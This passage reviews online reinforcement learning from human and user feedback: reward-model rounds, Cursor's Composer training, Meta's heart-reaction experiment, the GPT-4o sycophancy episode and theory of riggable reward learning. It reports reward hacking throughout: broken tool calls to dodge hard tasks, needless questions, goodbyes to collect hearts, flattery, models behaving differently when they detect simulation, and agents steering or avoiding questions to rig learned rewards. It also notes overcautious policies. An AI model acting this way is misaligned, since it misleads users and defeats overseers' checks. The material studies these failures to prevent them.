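3. The reward model changes slightly, so that it gives the judge's choices a higher probability under the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. The policy changes slightly, using the two judged answers and also the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16.
5. The policy changes again using 64 other prompts, for which the reward model scores the answers and the judge does nothing.

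The policy's update depends on p, the reward model's estimate of the probability that the judge would choose the first of two answers over the second. The update has strength p − ½ for the first answer and ½ − p for the second. If p is 0.73, the strengths are 0.23 and −0.23, so the first answer becomes more likely and the second less likely.

With this rule alone, performance improves for a while and then collapses, even though new choices keep arriving. Asghari and colleagues could delay the collapse by making smaller changes, or go back to a version from before it, but both gave worse results than adding a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every update. For example, a nudge of 0.05 changes the strengths above to 0.28 and −0.18.

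They show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely moves probability to other answers, including some that nobody has judged. The nudge counteracts this by favouring answers that the policy already gives.

The method also applies a KL penalty for distance from a running average of the policy's own recent versions, whereas most methods penalise distance from the original model. This limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move from the original model. That is reasonable when people keep judging new answers, because the reward model keeps getting data on the policy's current answers, but it would be risky with a fixed reward model.

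Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the human choices, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the full online method. A reward model can score any number of answers that no human has judged, so each human choice influences much more of the training.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

The most efficient method in the comparison also selects which answers to ask about. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and asking about many of those pairs would barely improve the reward model.

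To find useful comparisons, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the reward separately. Each network includes a random part that never changes, so their estimates differ at first. Training on the judge's choices brings the estimates together for similar answers, but they still differ where there is little relevant data. The networks add less than 5 percent to the reward model's size.

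For each prompt, the software asks about the pair with the greatest variance in the networks' predictions. Suppose half the networks give answer A a 90 percent chance of beating answer B, and the other half give it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent and the variance is 0.16, so the judge's choice will help show which half is right. If all 100 networks predict 50 percent, the average is the same but the variance is zero. Every network rates the two answers as about equally good, so asking would be a waste of time.

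In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." were the pair with the least variance, and "positive" and "Neutral" were the pair with the most. A choice between the last two would give some information about which answer is correct.

This method matched the results of 200,000 offline choices with fewer than 20,000. The saving comes from combining online updates with well-chosen questions, so an engineer who adopts only one should expect a smaller saving.

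All the choices came from the simulator trained on human feedback, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It picks answers at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning method also assumes. People may depart from it in ways that no formula predicts. The same simulator graded the finished policies, so a policy that exploited its flaws would have scored well. People may also find the most uncertain pairs the hardest to judge, which would reduce the benefit of asking about them.

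Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million online choices matching one billion offline ones. They got this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. The offline data stopped at 200,000 choices, so they had to extend that curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they had tested. This makes the 1,000-fold saving a guess, unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured experimentally.

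### What to keep from one round to the next

Most teams cannot update their models after every 64 choices, so they work in rounds. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final score is:

d(a − b log d + b log k)

In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the score from 3.1 to 7.4 at a distance of 10.3. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that more rounds always help, which Gao and colleagues say cannot be true once the rounds become very short.

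Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds directly. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a reference model with 7 billion parameters chose between them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. They ran nearly every version eight times with different random starting conditions, and varied three things:

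| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Only the latest round; an equally large sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one; the average or lowest score across all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| The policy's starting point | The original model; the last policy; a mixture of the two | Returning to the original was the most reliable |

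Repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation. After one round, the reference score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds with a fresh start each time, it stayed positive beyond that point for every method of combining the comparisons. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the researchers carried over from one round to the next.

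Keeping all the comparisons helped partly because it gave the reward model up to four times as much data. When Wolf and colleagues held the amount of data constant, using a sample from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone. Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling their data, although with reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the average or lowest score was nearly as good by the fourth round.

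New comparisons often failed to repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the last policy, the average reference score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new data about that policy's behaviour. Long training had made the policy's answers less varied, so there were fewer good alternatives to reward. Mixing the last policy with an earlier starting point improved the average result but could not repair the most badly damaged runs. Returning to the original model avoids the problem but discards whatever the last policy had learned.

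The simulated judge in this experiment applied the same standards throughout. People's standards can change, so old comparisons may no longer reflect them. An engineer can check for this without discarding the old comparisons by asking people to judge a sample of them again. If people reverse many of their earlier choices, the old comparisons should count for less.

### Weekly updates with human judges

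The best evidence from real people comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. Their reward models were least accurate at high scores because few of the judged answers were that good. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and choose between its answers, added these choices to the existing data, and trained new models.

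To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they compared two policies trained with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other used about 15,000 of those comparisons, plus 15,000 between answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several and 15,000 between answers from the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test shows that comparing better answers helps, but not how much of the improvement required weekly retraining, since some of the better answers came from picking the best of several.

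The choices also became harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 percent of the early comparisons, 70 percent of those between selected answers, and 67 percent of those between answers from the weekly models. Better answers differ in subtler ways, so a fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean the reward model got worse.

Trained policies also tend to give less varied answers, which makes the next batch of comparisons less informative. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by letting crowdworkers talk to several versions of the model from different stages of training at once.

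Other teams adopted similar cycles. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the developers of Llama 2, Meta's open language model, worked in weekly rounds and kept their initial 1.5 million comparisons in the data throughout. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers ran two rounds with an agent that built towers on request in a virtual world, and they also added the new data to the old. The coding tool Cursor now has a much shorter cycle of five hours.

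Teams that buy human judgements must work to the supplier's timetable. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract as six weekly deliveries. Teams often discard much of the early data because the instructions still need work, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They must book specialists in fields such as mathematics weeks ahead, so they cannot simply pause when the model isn't ready. A batch of data may be out of date by the time the training software can use it.

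### When fresh answers add little

Collecting new comparisons during training does not always help. Ziegler and colleagues found that it improved summaries but not cheerful story continuations. A simple preference for happy text probably applies to both the original model's continuations and the trained model's, so early comparisons were enough.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised case. The proof assumes that every prompt has one answer that is better than all others by at least a fixed margin, that the starting model can produce this answer, and that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. The expected loss from picking the answer the reward model scores highest then falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, so each halving of the loss takes a fixed number of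 extra comparisons. Online learning also works well in this case without deliberately seeking out uncertain answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, conclude that the number of comparisons existing online methods need can grow exponentially with the range of the reward. This is a problem when one answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, as in questions with a correct answer. The paper's method avoids this growth by choosing comparisons differently. Their finding is compatible with Kang's, which concerns how fast the loss shrinks as data accumulates, because a fixed number of extra comparisons can still be very large. Kang's assumption of a margin is also hard to justify for an essay or a piece of advice, where many answers may be about equally good.

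New feedback also doesn't help if people are asked the wrong question. To find weaknesses in their models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke harmful behaviour and choose the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of very good replies to harmful requests. Some policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any unhappiness. More choices of the same kind would not have corrected this, but training on more requests for ordinary help partly did. Bai and colleagues also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead.

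A system can also train on new answers without new human judgements. Dong and colleagues could not afford continuous human feedback, so they trained a model on existing public comparisons and had it judge each new round of answers. Earlier studies they cite found that this can work better than offline training, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. But nobody corrects the judging model, so its mistakes persist in every round.

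### A practical schedule

These results support a schedule along the following lines for a team that works in rounds:

1. Collect comparisons of the current policy's answers until the reward model predicts held-out choices clearly better than chance. For language models, Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 is a rough guide.
2. Split the comparisons into two halves and train a separate reward model on each. Train the policy on one and use the other only to check its progress.
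3. End the round when the second reward model's score stops rising. Save several versions of the policy along the way.
4. Have people compare the new version's answers with an older version's, without telling them which is which.
5. Collect the next comparisons from the newest versions. Choose most pairs by the reward models' disagreement and the rest at random. The random pairs give a fair measure of accuracy, because the others are unusually hard.
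6. Add the new comparisons to the old ones, ask people to judge some old pairs again, and train a new reward model on everything.
7. Train again from the original policy. Stop when people no longer prefer the new version to the last one.

Step 2 comes from Bai and colleagues. In their experiment, the two reward models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The check needs only some extra computing, but it misses any mistake that both halves of the data contain. If all the crowdworkers like confident answers, both reward models will score those answers highly. Step 4 is therefore worth the effort even when the automatic checks look good. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate successive versions of the policy, it improved, but not in line with the reward model's predictions.

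The interval between rounds should depend on how far the policy has moved and on these warning signs, more than on the calendar:

| Warning sign | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward model's score rises while the other one's is flat or falling | The policy is exploiting errors in one reward model | Stop the round and collect new comparisons |
| People prefer the new version less often than predicted | Over-optimisation, or a change in people's standards | Repeat some old comparisons to find out which |
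| Scores are higher than almost any in the comparison data | The reward model is guessing | Ask people about the highest-scoring answers |
| Answers become longer or more alike | The policy has found a shortcut, or has lost its variety | Compare long and short versions of the same answer; bring back older versions |
| The reward models disagree more about current answers than earlier ones | The policy has moved beyond the judged examples | Ask about the current answers now |
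| Predictions get worse on new comparisons | The reward model is out of date, or the answers are closer in quality | Have two people judge the same pairs; if they also disagree more, the pairs are harder |

Bai and colleagues' overcautious policies show why the third sign matters. The policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well within it. A single combined score would have hidden this difference, so it helps to track each quality separately.

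If several signs appear together, the team should return to the last version that people preferred, or to the original model, before continuing. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, keeping the newest policy and relying on new comparisons to repair it failed, though this approach uses less computing.

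## Using the reactions of people who use the system

Working in rounds requires people whose job is to compare answers. A product already in use can get judgements more cheaply from its users, who accept or ignore what it offers, press a thumbs-down button or ask again in different words. These signals are natural, and people often give them without thinking of them as feedback. Search engines have learned from users' clicks since the early 2000s, according to Microsoft. The signals still have to be converted into a reward. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes agents that infer the reward from many kinds of reaction, whereas engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, defined the reward themselves.

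### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

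0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance is therefore worth 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance is worth −0.15. The best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance is above 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training algorithm needs reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor kept releasing new versions during the day. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mainly gained by seeing fewer that they didn't want.

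Pressing Tab shows that a programmer wanted the code at that moment. It doesn't show that the code was correct.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits a project at the user's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

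1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor's data pipelines convert these interactions, which contain billions of word fragments, into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. The new version takes a set of regression tests, which check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

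Most training of coding models uses simulated projects. These imitate a computer well, but imitating the person who gives the instructions is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that models sometimes detect that they are in a simulation and behave differently.

Learning from real users has disadvantages too. A simulator can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real request produces only one, so the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch of them. A bad attempt also wastes the user's time. Cassano points out that the model has to be good before this training begins, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback.

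Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. The improvements are modest, and Cursor published them without margins of error. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in complaints.

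### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer never received a negative reward for those examples. As a result, it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. Of 100 tasks, 60 are easy, and the model completes 90 percent of them. The other 40 are hard, and it completes 20 percent.

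| | Tries every task | Makes a broken call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 62 | 54 |
| Average reward if Cursor discards broken calls | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Average reward if broken calls count as failures | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Discarding the broken calls more than triples the average reward, but users get less done. Each failed attempt at a hard task makes a real attempt less likely and shifts probability to other actions, including the broken call, which training never directly rewards but also never punishes. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

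Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Questions are helpful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking too many. Cursor's engineers noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward function to stabilise its behaviour.

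A reward of 0 for showing nothing works well for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. Composer's users ask it to do work, so the model should not be able to avoid a penalty by leaving the work undone.

### Which hacks would users catch?

Jackson and colleagues think training on real users increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the pipeline. But they also argue that hacks are more likely to be caught, because users who need working code will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

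Their own examples only partly support this. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call could see that the work wasn't done, but Cursor had discarded the example, so the user's reaction could not affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls. Needless questions may have annoyed people, but the engineers found that problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits.

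Other hacks would be harder for users to notice, or would even please them:

| Hack | What the user sees | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a tool call to avoid a hard task | The work isn't done | Complaint |
| Asking a needless question | A short delay | Irritation, or approval if the question seems thoughtful |
| Splitting code into tiny functions to improve a complexity score | Working code with an odd structure | Complaint, if they read the code |
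| Hiding an error message without fixing its cause | A program that seems to work | Approval until it fails |
| Praising a bad plan | An encouraging reply | Approval |

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes ingenious hacks in simulated tasks. In one, the model found the details of a deleted function in a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these hacks with automated monitoring tools. A user who only wanted working code might have been happy with either solution.

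### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can like behaviour that ought to worry the developer, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of its users.

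The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear even when this was inaccurate or bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs data, so it isn't clear how much of the problem that data caused.

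Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

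User feedback helped expose the problem, as Cursor's argument would predict, but only after the release. Ratings and complaints probably measure different things. A thumbs-up may mean that one reply was pleasant, but people notice that a model flatters everybody only after they have seen many replies or discussed them with others.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect more directly in an experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply, which happens to only about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

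| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28 percent increase means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The 9.7 percent increase is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent.

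The goodbyes were a reward hack. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. This version still received the most hearts, so its users' reactions did not expose the problem, which Han and colleagues found by reading the replies.

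The reward model predicted hearts very well, but more hearts did not always mean better replies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with changes in the number of hearts.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Few people press a reaction button, but many write another message. Researchers often study these follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs.

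Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that 26.5 percent of user messages in WildChat retried a request with some feedback, such as a correction or clarification, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise. These retries made up about 36 percent of messages after the first in each conversation. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, counted only explicit feedback and found complaints in 17 percent of follow-ups and praise in 1 percent. Satisfied users rarely say so by either count, and Cobot's creators suspected the same of their own users.

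Peng, Qi and colleagues used these messages to train a reward model. They had a language model sort the follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction and discarded the ambiguous middle level, which left about 186,000 replies with scores from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the probability that a reply's score is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6. The model beat conventional reward models on some standard tests and did worse on others.

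Users also complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng, Qi and colleagues found and corrected 572 low scores that came from such complaints. These were only 0.3 percent of the data, but correcting them made the smaller of their two reward models score the proper refusal higher in 90.4 percent of test cases, up from 28.5 percent. The correction also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserved an answer, from 97 to 72 percent. Han and colleagues had the same problem with heart reactions. Filtering their data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

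A follow-up can also show how to improve a reply. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory replies using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original reply. They also tried a reward model that used a summary of each user's past conversations. Ten people compared the trained models with the original model. They preferred the one trained on rewrites 72.6 percent of the time and the one trained with user-based rewards 74 percent of the time.

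Much of this improvement did not come from the users' feedback. In an automated evaluation of user satisfaction, the original model won 32.5 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT's replies. Training on new answers written without the feedback raised this to 46.3 percent, and using the feedback raised it to 52 percent. The rewrites also needed filtering by other reward models, a more conventional measure of quality. The gain in the evaluation was 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 points without it.

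Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success. They used a stronger model to write new replies where users had complained about the original ones, then trained weaker models on the new replies. When they trained Vicuna, a small model, on WildChat data, showing the stronger model the complaints raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, from 6.38 to 6.86. But it lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, from 28 to 23.4, below the score before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to look for unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

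A model can also learn from a user's follow-up message without a reward model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show a model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each word in its earlier reply. Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. If the word "water" had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.06 after it, the training signal for that word is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. The probability of "YES" hardly changes. Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, with a short written hint in place of the user's message, because one bad tool call among hundreds has almost no effect on the final reward.

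Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and none of its other benchmark scores fell. A smaller version improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on difficult maths and coding problems fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

The method relies on the model's judgment improving after it sees the user's reaction. If the model would back down when a user wrongly disputes a correct answer, training could teach it to give the wrong answer from the start. The method also produces no reward function to inspect, a drawback it shares with COACH.

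### Who reacts and who does not

All these methods learn most from people who react, and those people's preferences may differ from everyone else's. Meta's users gave hearts mostly in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing. Hearts also increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who look up a fact and leave have much less influence on the reward.

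A small group can therefore make a change look popular. Suppose a chatbot becomes more effusive, with these invented results:

| | Replies | Hearts before | Hearts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 10,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 45 | 36 |
| Total | 100,000 | 145 | 186 |

The total rises by 28 percent, although hearts become rarer in 90 percent of the conversations. Reporting each kind of use separately would reveal this, and so would asking a random sample of users for their opinion, including people who never react.

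Some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that this is partly why the requests before praise were slightly more toxic than average. Rewarding every reply that drew praise would encourage the model to comply with such requests.

Feedback from a wider range of users helps. Jin and colleagues compared two training sets of similar size, one from 1,268 people and one from 10, and the model trained on data from the larger group did better. Peng, Qi and colleagues also got better reward models from more users. But adding users doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues estimated that 50 percent preferred long, informative replies and 36 percent preferred concise ones, so any single default will disappoint many people. Learning a separate reward for each user avoids this, but makes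 it easier for a model to learn what flatters each person.

### Satisfaction now and benefit later

Even a reward that represented every user equally could favour the wrong behaviour, because people react before they know whether a reply has helped them. A student may prefer a chatbot that does their homework to one that makes them work through it, and discover only in the exam that they learned less. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

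Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure. Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. The odds of retention were 8 percent higher when the share of replies that received a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. Retention is also a poor measure of benefit, because someone may return out of dependence on the chatbot rather than because its advice was good.

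Programming has more objective outcomes, but some of them arrive late. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, and users to then give feedback less often but on a finished result. Cassano says the training cycle will then have to become longer again. Each reward will also cover many more actions, which will make credit assignment harder.

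A developer can use late outcomes to check whether the quick signal is still worth using, even though they arrive too late to guide a five-hour cycle. The developer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the advice had helped, or count how many accepted edits had needed repairs. If versions that get more hearts or have more of their edits kept do no better on these measures, the developer should stop training on that signal.

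## Preventing the agent from steering the feedback

The chatbot that said goodbye to collect hearts exploited a habit its users already had. An agent can also get more reward by changing what people say, or even what they want. This is possible whenever an agent learns its reward function while maximising it, because people's answers then affect how much reward it can get.

### The value of a leading question

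Suppose a household agent must find out whether its owner wants the house tidied or the roof repaired. It tidies well and repairs roofs badly, so it can get a reward of 10 if the owner chooses tidying but only 2 if the owner chooses the roof. If it asks a neutral question, each answer is equally likely, and its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it asks "You'd like me to tidy up, wouldn't you?", the owner chooses tidying 90 percent of the time, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Training it to maximize expected reward therefore teaches it to ask the leading question, even though nobody intended this.

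Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse such cases mathematically. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and h is the complete history of its actions and observations. The environment includes the people, so it determines how they would answer each question. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a probability for each possibility. A learning process is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | h), once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is then:

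V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h) × R(h)

The agent's actions change the history, which affects this formula in two ways. The history determines how well the agent has done under each reward function, R(h), which should guide its choices. But it also determines how probable each reward function is, P(R | h), which gives the agent an incentive to influence which reward function it learns.

A learning process is "unriggable" if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The household agent's process is riggable, because asking the fair question gives an average of 0.5A + 0.5B, while asking the leading question gives 0.9A + 0.1B.

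A stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", requires the correct reward function to depend only on the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but never change it. Formally, each environment μ must have a fixed rule P(R | μ) such that P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where the sum runs over the possible environments.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever answer comes back:

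- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child cannot make "banker" more likely. But it is influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the choice of whom to ask decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child simply picks a career by picking a parent.

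### What each condition removes, and what it costs

Suppose the engineer makes the household agent's learning process unriggable, so that everything it can do leaves A and B equally likely on average. The agent no longer gains by asking the leading question, since every way of settling the matter, including tossing a coin, is worth 6. If the time spent asking the owner reduces this value by 0.1 and tossing a coin doesn't reduce it, the agent tosses the coin, and the owner's wishes don't affect the result.

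In a worse case from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50 percent chance of being the side the agent must help, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

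An uninfluenceable process also removes this incentive. Suppose the owner already wants either A or B, with equal probability, and the agent's reward depends on which. When asked the leading question, owners who want A always say A, and owners who want B say A 80 percent of the time. The agent still hears A 90 percent of the time, but that answer is now weak evidence, because the chance that the owner really wants A is 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent. If doing the wrong job gives no reward, the expected reward from asking the leading question is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.2. The fair question reveals what the owner wants and still has an expected reward of 6, so the agent asks it.

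Both conditions are hard to satisfy. To make the process unriggable, the engineer must know how every available action shifts people's answers, which is hopeless for an agent that can write any sentence. To make it uninfluenceable, the engineer must also specify what the answers are evidence of. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for continuous human feedback, whose main advantage is that people can keep changing the reward.

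The two conditions are closer than these examples suggest. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may be defined on a larger set of environments, but it gives the same predictions about what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every complete history. A policy's value depends only on that average, so both processes have the same optimal policies.

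The counterpart may not be sensible, though. For the child with independent parents, it assigns 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor when both parents would say "banker", and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor when they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these average out to the banker's reward, as required. But the negative doctor term rewards the child for failing at medicine when both parents would say "banker", which no parent would mean by that answer.

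A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by an extra 1 under both reward functions. A child who would get a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy under all of them.

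### The career experiments

They then trained agents on the career problem in a small grid. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. The father stands next to the starting square and the mother is further away. An agent that has asked neither parent counts each reward at half its value.

The standard agent learned from whichever parent it reached first. The "counterfactual" agent maximised the reward it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother, whatever it actually did. No action can change what the mother would have said, so this process is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues treated the mother's answer as correct and trained each agent 1,000 times.

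| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother and back before taking the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

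In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking because the answer would lower its reward. It calculates its reward as 4.9 (half the value of the money, minus the penalty for one move), so an engineer who monitored only that figure would see nothing wrong. An agent that stops asking questions can therefore be as worrying as one that asks leading questions.

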